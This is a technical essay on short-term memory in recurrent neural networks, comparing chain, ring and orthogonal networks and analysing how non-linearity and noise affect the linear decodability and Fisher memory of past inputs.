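This is the Bussgang decomposition again, applied to the whole input history instead of a single number. Demir and Björnson give the version for vectors. *Bussgang revisited* (2024) treats essentially the case of a single neuron, where a wanted signal enters a non-linearity together with noise or interference. The output splits into a part proportional to the wanted signal and a part uncorrelated with it.

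Putting the split into the formula for linear decodability gives

m(k) = Var(s) c_kᵀ Γ^(-1) c_k

with

Γ = Var(s) Σ c_k c_kᵀ + R

where R is the covariance matrix of the remainder. In a linear network, c_k is W^k v and R is zero, which returns the earlier formula. A non-linearity therefore acts in two places. It changes the direction and length along which the readout can find each input, and it adds R to the variance from which the readout has to separate that input.

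Summing m(k) over all delays gives the total cost:

memory capacity = N − trace(Γ^(-1) R)

In the rotating tanh network, the decodabilities of the two inputs add up to 1.84 out of a capacity of 2. The remainder takes up the other 0.16 and may still be useful for other computations.

R is usually not diagonal. Demir and Björnson warn against assuming that the remainders of separate outputs are uncorrelated just because each output has its own non-linearity. They simulated a receiver with four antennas whose converters rounded the signals. At low resolution, most of the correlations between the rounding errors were non-zero and some were large. At high resolution, the correlations almost vanished. The remainders of neurons that receive overlapping mixtures of the same inputs can be correlated too. A readout can exploit such correlations, as the four-neuron combination did to cancel the product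 of a and b.

### The average derivative

If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the coefficient c_k has a simple meaning. It is the average sensitivity of the state to the input k steps back:

c_k = E[∂h_t / ∂s_(t-k)]

This is an instance of Stein's lemma. We can derive it by holding all the other inputs fixed and integrating by parts over s_(t-k). The derivative of the normal density is the density times −s/Var(s), so the integral that defines the covariance becomes Var(s) times the average derivative. Averaging over the other inputs completes the proof. *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (2023), which uses the lemma for a different purpose, stresses that regression estimates the average gradient, not the gradient at any one point.

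The formula is simple because the inputs are independent. *Optimal cleaning for singular values of cross-covariance matrices* (2019) states the lemma for correlated normal variables. There, the covariance of a function with one variable is the sum of the function's average derivatives with respect to all the variables, each weighted by the covariance of its variable with the original one. If the inputs were correlated, a neuron could therefore covary with an old input that had no effect on it.

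The chain rule shows how other inputs enter the derivative. Let F_j be the diagonal matrix holding the slope of f for every neuron at step j. Then

∂h_t / ∂s_(t-k) = F_t W F_(t-1) W … W F_(t-k) v

In a linear network, every F_j is the identity matrix and the product is W^k v, whatever the inputs are. With tanh, each slope depends on the neuron's total input at that step, which depends on all the inputs that have reached the neuron by then. The derivative therefore varies with the input history, while the readout's weights stay the same.

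The formula for the average derivative requires normally distributed inputs, but the split doesn't. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability and passes through tanh once. The output is always tanh(1), or 0.76, times the input, so the coefficient is 0.76, although the slope of tanh at both values is only 0.42. The same inputs would also remove the interference from the rotating network, because the term −2ab² depends on the newer input only through b². Since b² is the same for +1 and −1, the term becomes a fixed multiple of a, which the readout can absorb.

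### How a varying derivative turns signal into remainder

Interference is easiest to isolate when the old input is so weak that tanh hardly distorts it. For small a, the difference between the neurons of the rotating network is approximately

2a f'(b)

The slope f'(b) is a multiplier set by the newer input. It is 1 when b = 0, 0.79 when b = 0.5, 0.42 when b = 1 and 0.07 when b = 2. We can write the slope as its average plus a deviation. The average times 2a is proportional to the old input, so a linear readout can use it. The deviation times 2a also carries the old input, but multiplied by a factor whose sign depends on s_2. Averaged over s_2, this term's correlation with s_1 is zero, so it belongs to the remainder.

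The share that stays readable is

R² = (average slope)² / average squared slope

For a standard normal s_2, the average slope is 0.73 and the average squared slope is 0.59, which gives an R² of 0.89. Without s_2, the R² for such a weak signal would be practically 1, so the whole loss of 11 per cent is due to interference. The loss occurs because the slope varies with s_2. A constant slope, however small, would not reduce the R².

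When s_1 is also standard normal, distortion and interference occur together. The linear part accounts for 88 per cent of the variance of the difference. About 4 per cent is distortion, a non-linear function of s_1 alone, and about 8 per cent is interference, which depends on s_2. Distortion would be 6 per cent if s_2 were always zero. It is lower here because averaging over many values of s_2 makes the response to s_1 slightly more linear, which offsets a little of the loss caused by the varying slope.

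### The same effect in large random networks

For a large random network, the average of the long product of slopes and weights has a closed form under some simplifying assumptions. Haruna and Nakajima (2019), in *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos in driven random recurrent networks*, studied echo state networks with weak, normally distributed inputs. Their f is a rescaled error function, which resembles tanh but makes the integrals solvable. They treat neurons as statistically independent, an approach known as mean-field theory. The average derivative of a neuron's total input with respect to the input n steps back is then the neuron's entry in V^n v, where

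V = W / √(1 + (π/2) Σ²)

and Σ² is the variance of the neuron's total input, both external and recurrent. The factor multiplying W is the average slope of f. On average, then, an old input travels through the network as if the network were linear with weaker connections. The more varied activity there is in the network, the weaker these effective connections become.

To test this, they ran a simulation for a million steps and picked out the moments when a past input had been close to 0.1. A neuron's mean total input at those moments agreed well with the formula. The theory is less reliable in strongly stable networks, where shared input makes the neurons statistically dependent. In those networks, it mispredicted how memory divides between the most recent input and older ones.

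The formula for V gives only the readable part. For the full effect of a small change in an old input, one needs the average squared slope, which appears in Haruna and Nakajima's formula for the growth rate of small disturbances. Dividing the square of the average slope by the average squared slope gives the share of the effect that stays linear at each step:

√(1 + πΣ²) / (1 + (π/2) Σ²)

For Σ² = 0.5 this share is 0.90, close to the 0.89 of the two-neuron example. The shares multiply from step to step, so after ten steps only about a third of the squared response is still the same for all input histories. The old input still affects the state, but the size and sign of its effect depend more and more on the inputs that followed. For Σ² = 0.01 the share is 0.9999 per step, and about 99 per cent is left after 100 steps.

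Networks in continuous time follow the same principle. In *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2016) gave each neuron of a random tanh network its own fluctuating input and asked how well a linear readout could recover the component common to all the inputs. They too used the normal distribution of the inputs to turn correlations into average responses. They found that memory increases with the product of the gain and the average slope. Other fluctuations reduce memory by pushing neurons away from the steep centre of tanh, which lowers the average slope, and by adding variance to the activities from which the readout must extract the signal.

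Both theories assume that the readout uses only a small fraction of the neurons, which justifies ignoring correlations between neurons. Such a readout can't undo linear mixing. In the rotating network, it would be like reading a single neuron, which gives an R² of 0.5 for each input even without a non-linearity. The theories' memory curves therefore include losses that a readout of every neuron could avoid.

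## The chain and orthogonal networks compared

Orhan and Pitkow ran a simulation in which distortion and interference can both occur. They fed random inputs to a chain and to a random orthogonal network and measured how well a linear readout recovered the oldest input. With non-linear neurons, the chain did better. They attributed this to normality, arguing that a chain only distorts each signal, while a normal network also mixes it with the others. But normality is not the cause of the chain's advantage, because one can build an orthogonal network that scores exactly as well as the chain, and a non-normal network that scores as badly as the random orthogonal one.

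### The experiment

Both networks had 100 neurons and a gain of 1.01, and neither was trained. In each trial, the network started at rest and received 100 independent, normally distributed inputs, s_1 to s_100, and Orhan and Pitkow recorded its final state, h_100. They ran 250 trials and used linear regression to predict s_1 from h_100. The test therefore measures linear decodability at delay 99, the longest delay that a chain of 100 neurons can hold.

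The test had three versions. In linear networks without noise, the readout recovered s_1 perfectly from both networks, as theory requires. In linear networks with noise, the readout was more accurate for the chain. The third version had no noise and used the non-linearity elu. The readout was again more accurate for the chain, as it was with tanh and relu.

The earlier calculation of distortion gives the R² that the chain should reach with unlimited data. For standard normal inputs and a gain of 1.01, R² at delay 99 is 0.68 with tanh and about 0.73 with relu or elu. The neuron that holds s_1 receives no signal from any other time, so distortion causes all of this loss. Any further loss in the orthogonal network must come from interference or from differences in how that network distorts a signal.

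### What 250 trials can show

A regression with 100 neurons and a constant has 101 coefficients, so with only 250 trials it can fit a good deal of chance variation. When the true R² is zero, the average R² on the fitted data is (p − 1)/(n − 1) for p coefficients and n trials (*Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, The Book of Statistical Proofs), which here is 100/249, or 0.40. The standard deviation is about 0.04, by the formula in *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (Soch, 2025). A network that had lost every trace of s_1 would therefore still give an R² between about 0.3 and 0.5 on the trials used for the fit.

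The meaning of a reported R² therefore depends on whether it comes from the fitted trials or new ones. The unexplained share of the variance is about 0.6 times its true value on the fitted trials and about 1.7 times its true value on new trials, where chance errors in the fitted weights add to it. For a tanh chain with a true R² of 0.68, the expected score is 0.81 on fitted trials and 0.46 on new ones. For a network with a true R² of zero, the expected scores are 0.40 and −0.68. A negative value means the readout does worse than always guessing the average input.

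The chain scores higher than the orthogonal network with either choice. Scoring on the fitted trials shrinks the difference between two networks, so if Orhan and Pitkow did this, they understated the chain's advantage. It would matter more for the absolute values, because a score of 0.5 for the orthogonal network would suggest half of a perfect memory when the true figure was about 0.16. Scoring on the fitted trials can't explain the perfect scores in the linear, noiseless case, since 101 coefficients can't fit 250 arbitrary numbers exactly.

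### One delay out of a hundred

A more serious limit is that the test covers only one delay. Memory capacity is a sum over all delays, and two forgetting curves can cross, so the network that does better at one delay may not have the higher capacity.

For tanh, the average-derivative formula gives a rough estimate of the orthogonal network's whole curve. Suppose its input vector v has length one, so that each standard normal input reaches a typical neuron with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Activity builds up until tanh removes as much variance at each step as the new input and the gain add, which happens when a neuron's total input has a variance of about 0.08. At that level, the average slope of tanh is 0.93, so each step multiplies the readable trace of an old input by 1.01 × 0.93, or 0.94. After 99 steps, only a few thousandths of the trace remain.

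In the chain, an input of 1 still has a size of about 0.19 at the same delay. Tanh shrinks it too, but the slope of tanh gets closer to one as the trace gets smaller, so the decline slows. In the orthogonal network, newer inputs keep mixing into the same neurons and hold the average slope at 0.93 however small the old trace has become, so the trace declines exponentially.

A readout recovers an input more accurately when the input's trace is large relative to the remainder, the part of the state that is uncorrelated with every input. In this estimate, the remainder has a variance of about 0.002 per neuron, small enough that recent inputs are easy to decode. If we treat the remainder as independent noise and the input directions as random, the orthogonal network's R² stays above 0.9 for the ten most recent inputs, while the chain's falls from 0.93 to about 0.8. The curves cross between delays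 30 and 40, and by delay 99 the orthogonal network's R² is below 0.01. The capacities are roughly 45 for the orthogonal network and a little over 70 for the chain.

On these assumptions the chain has the better memory overall, but the orthogonal network would have done better in a test at delay 10. In the two-neuron example in the previous section, the rotating network likewise retained the newer input better, while the chain retained the older one better.

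Kleyko and colleagues measured a curve of this shape. They fed random sequences drawn from four symbols to a random orthogonal network with 256 tanh neurons and a gain of 0.98, and trained a linear readout for each delay. Each symbol's input vector had length one, as in the estimate. Recall was almost perfect up to a delay of about 40 and then fell. They measured the share of symbols recalled correctly instead of R², so the heights of the two curves aren't comparable, but the estimate predicts both the plateau and the drop.

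The estimate depends on the length of v. A longer input vector pushes the neurons further into the flat part of tanh, which shortens the plateau. A chain also distorts weaker inputs less. Comparing the two networks fairly therefore requires stating the size of the input as well as the type of matrix.

With relu, the contrast at long delays is even larger. The average slope of relu is about one half when a neuron's total input is negative as often as positive. In a network that mixes its inputs, the readable trace of an input therefore roughly halves at every step and becomes unusable long before delay 99. In the chain, only the first application of relu loses information about the input.

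### An orthogonal network that scores like the chain

Normality alone does not cause the interference. A ring that receives input only at its first neuron does not show it, even though the ring is orthogonal when its weights are one and remains normal with a gain of 1.01.

If the ring starts at rest, the first neuron holds f(s_1) after the first input and the rest hold zero. At the next step this value moves to the second neuron, while the first receives s_2 and the last neuron's value, which is zero. The first neuron therefore holds f(s_2), as in the chain. The connection from last to first carries zero until s_1 reaches neuron 100 at step 100. Elu, tanh and relu all map zero to zero, so neurons that the inputs have not yet reached stay at zero.

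The ring and the chain are therefore in the same state after 100 inputs, so any decoder, linear or not, scores the same on both. If Orhan and Pitkow had used the ring as their orthogonal network, the non-linear test would have shown no difference between it and the chain.

The two networks also perform equally well on this test when every neuron receives fresh, independent noise at each step. The noise that circulates in the ring never reaches s_1, because that signal enters neuron 1 at step 1, reaches neuron 2 at step 2 and so on, always one step ahead of anything that has passed through the extra connection. If both networks are linear, with standard normal inputs and noise of standard deviation 0.1, R² for s_1 is 0.70 in each.

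A random orthogonal network would score roughly 0.6 under the same conditions. Its 100 input directions overlap, whereas the ring's are perpendicular, and separating overlapping directions takes larger readout weights, which magnify the noise. The chain has less noise than the ring in the neurons that hold more recent inputs, but the test didn't cover those neurons.

The ring and the chain first differ at step 101, when the chain discards s_1 and the ring adds it to s_101 in the first neuron, before tanh is applied. The interference is small at first because, after 100 applications of tanh at a gain of 1.01, the old signal has a size of about 0.19, while the new one has a standard deviation of 1. R² for the newest input falls from 0.93 to about 0.90, and about 2 per cent of the variance of s_1 can still be decoded. Because tanh shrinks old signals before they return to the first neuron, the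 ring behaves much like a chain even in a long stream.

Relu and elu don't shrink positive signals, so at a gain of 1.01 a positive signal comes back 2.7 times as large after each trip round the ring. In a long stream the activity would grow without limit, whereas the chain remains stable because its signals leave at the end. Lowering the gain to 0.97 solves the problem, because positive signals then return at 5 per cent of their original size. With relu, lowering the gain doesn't make a noiseless readout less accurate.

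### A non-normal network that mixes its inputs

The reverse construction starts from the chain. Choose any orthogonal matrix Q and define a new network with

W' = Q W Qᵀ and v' = Q v

This amounts to describing the chain in rotated coordinates. The new matrix is exactly as non-normal as the old one, because

W'W'ᵀ − W'ᵀW' = Q (WWᵀ − WᵀW) Qᵀ

and a rotation can't turn a non-zero matrix into zero or change its size.

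A theory of linear networks predicts the same memory for the chain and its rotated copy. If the chain's state is h, the rotated network's state is Qh, and the readout weights Qu give the same estimate from Qh as u gives from h. Independent noise of equal strength in every neuron doesn't change this, because rotation leaves the noise covariance unchanged.

The chain and the rotated chain can behave differently with a non-linearity f, because f acts on each neuron separately. Rotating a state and then applying f gives a different result from applying f and then rotating. In the rotated chain, a single neuron receives a weighted sum of many inputs, and f acts on that sum.

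For two neurons and a rotation by 45 degrees, v' is (1, 1)/√2 and W' has the rows (−1/2, −1/2) and (1/2, 1/2). Like the 90-degree rotation in the previous section, W' turns equal activities (a, a) into (−a, a). After two steps, the orthogonal network with that 90-degree rotation therefore reaches the same state as the rotated chain if its input enters through both neurons, and the same state as the unrotated chain if its input enters through one. These four cases separate the effect of normality from the effect of mixing. The table gives R² for s_1 after two steps, with tanh and standard normal inputs.

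| Recurrent matrix | Each input in its own neuron | Inputs mixed in both neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Non-normal | chain: 0.90 | rotated chain: 0.88 |
| Orthogonal | 90-degree rotation: 0.90 | 90-degree rotation: 0.88 |

Changing the type of matrix makes no difference in either column. Changing how the inputs are combined lowers R² by 0.02. The drop is small because s_1 is combined with only one other input and passes through tanh only twice.

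The effect is much larger with 100 neurons. If Q is random, every neuron of the rotated chain receives a little of every input. The estimate for the random orthogonal network then applies almost unchanged, because it depends on the variance of each neuron's total input and the average slope of f, neither of which depends on normality. The next table gives the expected R² for s_1 in Orhan and Pitkow's test. The values for the chain and the ring come from the distortion calculation, and those for the other two networks are the rough estimates above.

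| Network | Recurrent matrix | Input enters | Tanh | Relu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | non-normal | first neuron | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Ring | normal | first neuron | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Random orthogonal | normal | all neurons | below 0.01 | practically 0 |
| Rotated chain | non-normal | all neurons | below 0.01 | practically 0 |

The outcome depends on whether signals from different times are in the same neuron when f is applied. Normality can't determine the outcome, because rotating the coordinates always preserves normality but can change the effect of a neuron-by-neuron non-linearity.

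Orhan and Pitkow's explanation is still correct for their own simulation. A matrix drawn at random from all orthogonal matrices is dense, so it mixes signals from different times, and such a draw would almost never produce a ring. Their result is good evidence that random orthogonal networks lose very old inputs faster than chains do, but it doesn't extend to normal networks in general. It also doesn't imply that making a network less normal will reduce interference, unless the change also keeps signals in separate neurons.

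### Measurements on ring-shaped networks

Researchers had studied rings as practical networks well before this experiment. Rodan and Tiňo asked in *Minimum Complexity Echo State Network* (2011) how simple an echo state network can be without losing performance. Their main proposal, the simple cycle reservoir, is a ring with equal recurrent weights. They compared it with a delay line, a delay line with added weak backward connections, and an ordinary random network. The delay line has the same matrix as the chain, so comparing it with the ring compares a non-normal matrix with a normal one.

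The input enters every neuron in all of these networks. In the ring and the two delay lines, the input weights have equal size, and their signs follow an irregular pattern. A neuron in the delay line therefore receives its predecessor's activity plus a new input at every step, so the delay line mixes signals from different times as much as the ring does.

For linear neurons, they proved that the ring's memory capacity is

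N − (1 − r^(2N))

where r is the recurrent weight. They counted from delay 1. The missing 1 − r^(2N) is the decodability of the present input, so the total from delay 0 is N. The proof requires that v and its cyclic shifts be linearly independent. With signs that alternate between plus and minus, shifting v by one place only reverses it. All inputs then lie along one direction, and the ring remembers no more than a single neuron. In Rodan and Tiňo's experiments, regular sign patterns did indeed make performance worse.

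They also measured the capacity of linear networks with 20 neurons, using delays from 1 to 40 and averaging over ten runs.

| Linear network | Measured capacity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 19.48 | 1.29 |
| Delay line | 19.44 | 0.89 |
| Delay line with backward connections | 18.42 | 0.96 |
| Random | 18.25 | 1.46 |

The theoretical value is almost exactly 19 for both the ring and a delay line with independent input directions. The measured values are slightly higher, as expected from chance correlations in a finite stream of data. There is no meaningful difference between the ring and the delay line. Rodan and Tiňo noted that this was surprising given earlier work by Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky, which had ranked normal networks below non-normal ones. However, that ranking applies to linear networks with noise, and without noise the theory gives both types the same capacity.

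For tanh neurons, they measured prediction error instead of memory capacity. One task was to predict the 20th-order NARMA system, a standard artificial time series whose next value depends on its last 20 values and on the product of the current input and the input 19 steps earlier. With 100 neurons, the average error was 0.174 for the ring, 0.184 for the delay line and 0.235 for the random network, where 1 is the error of always predicting the mean. The ring also had the lowest average error with 50, 150 and 200 neurons. Its lead over the delay line was always smaller than the spread between runs, so it is safest to treat the two as performing equally well.

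This result is expected if mixing matters and normality doesn't, because both networks mix their inputs. The evidence is indirect, since performance on the task depends on non-linear computation as well as memory. The ring also didn't perform as well at every size. With 800 tanh neurons, its error was 0.093, compared with 0.047 for the random network.

Kleyko and colleagues later compared permutation matrices, which are orthogonal and connect the neurons in one or more rings, with random orthogonal matrices. The input again entered every neuron. Linear networks without decay recalled symbols equally well with either type of matrix, as long as the sequence was shorter than the rings. They recalled every symbol in a sequence equally well, whatever its delay.

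When tanh neurons replaced the linear ones, recall was no longer equal across delays. Even with a gain of one, the permutation networks recalled recent symbols better than old ones, and stronger inputs made the old ones fade faster. A permutation matrix never adds the activities of two neurons together, so it keeps inputs separate when they enter at one neuron. In these networks, inputs mixed only because each step added a new signal to every neuron.

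This suggests that feeding the input to a single neuron would protect memory in a ring. Rodan and Tiňo also tried this, and it either made no difference to their prediction errors or increased them. On the NARMA task, part of the reason is that a linear readout needs the product of two inputs that arrive 19 steps apart. A tanh network can produce such a product only if both inputs are combined in the same neuron.

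## How far non-linearity acts like noise

The losses caused by noise and by non-linearity enter the equations in the same form, but they respond differently to weaker inputs, better decoders and a change of coordinates. The theory of noisy linear networks, which strongly favours non-normal ones, is therefore a poor guide to what a non-linearity does, and it cannot be relied on to show which non-linear networks remember best. Orhan and Pitkow found that the chain outperformed a random orthogonal network both when the networks were linear with noise and when they were non-linear without noise. They concluded that "non-linearity and noise induce similar effects", but this does not hold in general.

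### Information in a noisy state

The theory is the work of Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*. They studied linear networks that receive fresh noise at every step:

h_t = W h_(t-1) + v s_t + z_t

The entries of z_t are independent and normally distributed with variance ε. The recurrent connections carry old noise forward just as they carry old inputs, so the noise in the state builds up to the covariance

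C = ε (I + WWᵀ + W²(W²)ᵀ + …)

For a given history of inputs, the state is normally distributed around its noiseless value with covariance C. A small change δ in the input k steps back shifts the centre of this distribution by δW^k v. Fisher information measures how easily an observer could detect the shift:

J(k) = vᵀ (W^k)ᵀ C^(-1) W^k v

J(k) is the squared size of the shift relative to the noise in its direction. If the observer knows all the other inputs, no unbiased estimate of s_(t-k) can have a variance below 1/J(k). The sum of J(k) over all delays k ≥ 0 is the total Fisher memory, J_tot.

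Unless stated otherwise, v has length one and ε = 1 below. Any other noise variance divides every J by ε. With these values, a network without recurrent connections has J(0) = 1 and no information about older inputs, so a total J of one is equivalent to observing one input once through the noise.

### Why normal networks have a total of one

In a normal network, the calculation splits into N separate ones. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of W and a_i the components of v along its perpendicular eigenvectors. Along eigenvector i, a signal shrinks by the factor |λ_i| at each step, and so does the noise. The accumulated noise variance is a geometric series:

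1 + |λ_i|² + |λ_i|⁴ + … = 1/(1 − |λ_i|²)

The squared signal after k steps is |a_i|² |λ_i|^(2k). Dividing it by the noise variance and adding up the eigenvectors gives

J(k) = Σ |a_i|² |λ_i|^(2k) (1 − |λ_i|²)

Summing the powers of |λ_i|² over k cancels the last factor and leaves Σ |a_i|², the squared length of v, so J_tot = 1. This requires only that the network be stable, with every |λ_i| below one. Slower decay preserves old signals for longer, but it also preserves old noise, and the two effects cancel exactly in the total.

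A designer can still choose how the total divides between the present and the past. Tiňo (2018), in *Asymptotic Fisher Memory of Randomized Linear Symmetric Echo State Networks*, shows that the part about past inputs is largest when v points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In a large random symmetric network with a spectral radius close to one, nearly all the information then concerns past inputs, compared with only a quarter when v has equal components along all the eigenvectors.

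The limit of one depends on where the noise enters. Tiňo distinguishes this dynamic noise, which circulates in the network, from observation noise, which affects only the measurement of the state and doesn't accumulate. An orthogonal network with a gain of one and only observation noise has J(k) = 1/ε at every delay, so its total over all delays grows without limit.

### A fixed budget over directions

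For any linear network, normal or not, the total is

J_tot = vᵀ M v, with M = Σ (W^k)ᵀ C^(-1) W^k

With ε = 1, the trace of M equals the trace of C^(-1) Σ W^k (W^k)ᵀ, which is the trace of C^(-1)C and so equals N. M has no negative eigenvalues, so no eigenvalue can exceed N, and neither can J_tot. This is the general upper bound of Ganguli and colleagues.

The trace also equals the sum of J_tot over N perpendicular choices of v, so the average of J_tot over input directions is one for every network. In normal networks J_tot is one in every direction, while in non-normal networks it is higher in some directions and lower in others.

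These results assume a stable network that has run for ever. Lee (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, proves their counterparts for a network that starts at rest and runs for n steps. The sums then stop after n terms, so they stay finite even with a gain of one or more. The trace is still N, and in a normal network M is exactly the identity matrix, whatever n and whatever the gain. The converse already follows from two steps, for which

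M = I + (I + WWᵀ)^(-1) − (I + WᵀW)^(-1)

This equals the identity matrix only if W is normal (WWᵀ = WᵀW). For a chain of two neurons with weight one, M has 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The total is therefore 1.5 when the input feeds the first neuron and 0.5 when it feeds the second.

The directions become more unequal in some networks than in others. Lee took random orthogonal matrices for 32 neurons and made them non-normal by stretching the coordinates. When the largest stretch was 10 times the smallest, the best input direction had a total of 4.3 after 2,048 steps and the worst had 0.045. With a ratio of 100, the totals were 7.7 and 0.0008.

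Training can find the good directions. Lee added a separate store to the network and trained only the input weights and a readout to recall one particular input. Training never used the Fisher matrix, but in the median run it found a direction with over 99.8 per cent of the greatest possible information about that input, compared with between 14 and 26 per cent for a random direction. All these systems were linear, and Lee leaves open whether non-linear networks learn such directions.

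### How a chain beats its own noise

The chain is the simplest network with a direction far above the average. With weights of one and input at the first neuron, an input at delay k sits in neuron k + 1 at its original size. That neuron also holds the noise added to the signal at each of the k + 1 neurons on the way, so

J(k) = 1/(k + 1)

For 100 neurons the total is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. If the input entered at the last neuron instead, the total would be 0.01.

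With a gain of g, the signal is multiplied by g at each step. Noise that entered near the start grows with it, but noise that entered later has had fewer steps to grow. If g is above one, J(k) therefore levels off at 1 − 1/g², and its total grows in proportion to N. At a gain of one the total grows only with the logarithm of N, and below one it stops growing, as Ganguli notes. The table shows this for 100 neurons.

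| Gain | Size of an input of 1 at neuron 100 | J(99) | J_tot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | practically 0 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 5.2 |
| 1.01 | 2.7 | 0.023 | 6.3 |
| 1.1 | about 12,500 | 0.17 | 19 |
| 2 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | 0.75 | 75 |

This growth is called transient amplification because the signal grows for N steps and then disappears. The network is stable at any gain because all its eigenvalues are zero. In a stable normal network, a signal can only shrink from one step to the next.

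The growth has to be fast enough. Write S(i) for the squared length of W^i v, the signal's power after i steps. In any linear network, some of the noise added at each step points in the same direction as the signal and is amplified with it from then on. Counting only this part of the noise gives

J(k) ≤ 1 / (1/S(0) + 1/S(1) + … + 1/S(k))

A chain reaches this bound exactly. J(k) stays above a fixed level only if the sum in the denominator stays finite, which requires S(i) to grow faster than linearly in i. This is why Ganguli and colleagues require a network with a total of order N to amplify its input "superlinearly" for about N steps.

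### Neurons with a limited range

No real neuron can carry a signal 12,500 times the size of its input, let alone 10²⁹ times. Ganguli and colleagues show that if the neurons have a limited range, the total cannot exceed the order of √N.

The bound above leads to this limit in a few lines. Suppose that the inputs have variance one and that a neuron responds linearly only while the variance of its activity stays below R². The inputs contribute S(0) + S(1) + … to the summed variance of all the neurons, so this sum can't exceed NR². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the sum of k + 1 positive numbers and the sum of their reciprocals is at least (k + 1)². Therefore

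J(k) ≤ NR²/(k + 1)²

J(k) is also at most 1, because S(0) = 1. Summing the smaller of the two bounds over all delays gives a total of at most 2R√N. For 10,000 neurons with R = 1, this limit is 200, while the general bound is 10,000.

To get close to the limit, a network has to amplify a signal without making any single neuron more active. A widening chain does this by copying the signal into more neurons at each step. In Ganguli's design, the number of neurons in a layer grows in proportion to its depth and the connection weights shrink in the same proportion, so each neuron receives roughly the average of the layer before it. The signal stays the same size in every neuron, while the averaging removes part of the noise.

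Ganguli's example has 135 layers and about 9,000 neurons. If a neuron's own memory lasts 10 milliseconds, the network holds the last 1.35 seconds of its input. With one neuron in the first layer, two in the second and so on, and unit noise in each neuron, the calculation above gives

J(k) = 1 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k + 1))

In the last layer this is 0.18, compared with 0.007 at the same delay in a simple chain with a gain of one. The total is 32 for the widening chain and 5.5 for a simple chain of 135 neurons. According to Ganguli, the total is proportional to the number of layers. In this version it grows slightly more slowly, because the layers widen only just in proportion to their depth.

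Toyoizumi objects that the design needs fine-tuning, because the gain from layer to layer must be almost exactly one. Over 134 steps, a gain of 0.97 would shrink the signal to less than 2 per cent, and a gain of 1.03 would enlarge it more than fifty times. The √N limit applies only to neurons that stay in their linear range. Toyoizumi's strongly non-linear chains, which remove noise at every step, retain inputs for longer.

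### What Fisher memory assumes about the other inputs

J(k) is defined with every other input held fixed and, as Lee states explicitly, treated as known. A linear readout usually has to recover one unknown input from a state that contains many others. The overlap between these inputs appears in the off-diagonal entries J_kl of the full Fisher matrix, not in J(k), so summing the diagonal leaves it out.

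White and colleagues treat the other inputs as unknown. For inputs of variance one, they use the ordinary formula for linear decodability with noise included in the state covariance:

m(k) = (W^k v)ᵀ Γ^(-1) W^k v, with Γ = Σ W^k v (W^k v)ᵀ + C

If the other inputs were known, the decodability would be J(k)/(1 + J(k)). Overlap between inputs can only lower it. A chain has no overlap, so its decodability equals J(k)/(1 + J(k)).

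The identity network and the random orthogonal network show how much this matters. Both are normal and all their eigenvalues have the same magnitude, so at equal gain they have the same J(k) at every delay. The table compares the two networks in a setting that White and colleagues used, with 400 neurons, a noise variance of 0.0001 and a squared gain of 0.98. The last column uses their approximate formula for random orthogonal networks, which agreed well with their simulations except when the gain was very close to one.

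| Delay | J(k), both networks | R² if other inputs are known | R², identity | R², random orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.995 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 27 | 0.96 | 0.003 | 0.92 |

Fisher memory can't tell a network that confuses all its inputs from one that keeps nearly all of them apart.

A total of one for normal networks can also be enough to decode a few hundred inputs. With a noise variance of 0.0001, the total becomes 10,000, which is plenty for each input when spread over a few hundred. R² can't exceed one, so raising J(k) from 100 to 1,000 hardly improves a readout.

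With stronger noise, the total does limit how many inputs can be recovered. A normal network with a total of 1/ε can have J(k) of at least one, and hence R² of at least 0.5, for at most 1/ε inputs. White and colleagues calculated that a large random orthogonal network, at its best gain, reaches about 1/(eε) inputs, where e is 2.718. For ε = 0.01 that is 37 inputs, and adding neurons doesn't raise the number. At the same noise level, a chain of 100 neurons with a gain of one keeps R² at 0.5 or above for all 100 inputs. The orthogonal network's memory grows with N only if the noise variance falls in proportion to 1/N.

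Interference from inputs older than N steps also affects the best gain. For a chain, White and colleagues found that a gain of one was best at every noise level. The orthogonal network did best with a gain below one, even as the noise approached zero. In the setting of the table, its best gain was about 0.99.

The assumption about other inputs also affects how to interpret Orhan and Pitkow's noisy experiment. They regarded the chain's better score as a prediction of the Fisher theory. The theory gives the chain a higher total J, but they tested only the oldest input, in a network that started from rest. For that input, J is 0.023/ε in the chain and in any orthogonal network with the same gain of 1.01. The random orthogonal network's lower R² must therefore come from the overlap between its inputs, which J(k) does not include.

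### The formal likeness

Adding up the decodabilities of White and colleagues over all delays gives the memory capacity of a noisy linear network:

memory capacity = N − trace(Γ^(-1) C)

Splitting a non-linear network's state into a linear part and a remainder gave the same expression, with R, the covariance of the remainder, in place of C. A linear readout therefore performs equally well on two networks with the same input directions and the same covariances, even if the extra variation comes from noise in one and from products and powers of the inputs in the other.

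Treating the remainder as independent noise can therefore simplify calculations, as it did for the rough forgetting curve of the tanh orthogonal network in the previous section.

Yet even for a linear readout, the match is incomplete. White and colleagues observe that noise in the chain corrupts the signals but leaves their directions fixed. A non-linearity also changes the readable traces, so a noisy linear network would need weaker connections as well as the right noise to imitate a tanh network.

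### Weaker inputs and longer delays

Noise has the same strength whether the inputs are strong or weak, so weaker inputs are harder to read. Suppose a linear neuron holds an input plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. The readout loses 1 per cent of the input's variance to noise if the input has a standard deviation of 1, and half if the input has a standard deviation of 0.1.

Passing an input through tanh once has the opposite effect. The leading term of the distortion is x³/3, so for weak inputs the variance of the distortion falls as the sixth power of the input's standard deviation, while the variance of the signal falls as the square. The readout loses about 7 per cent of the variance when the standard deviation is 1, and about 0.006 per cent when it is 0.1.

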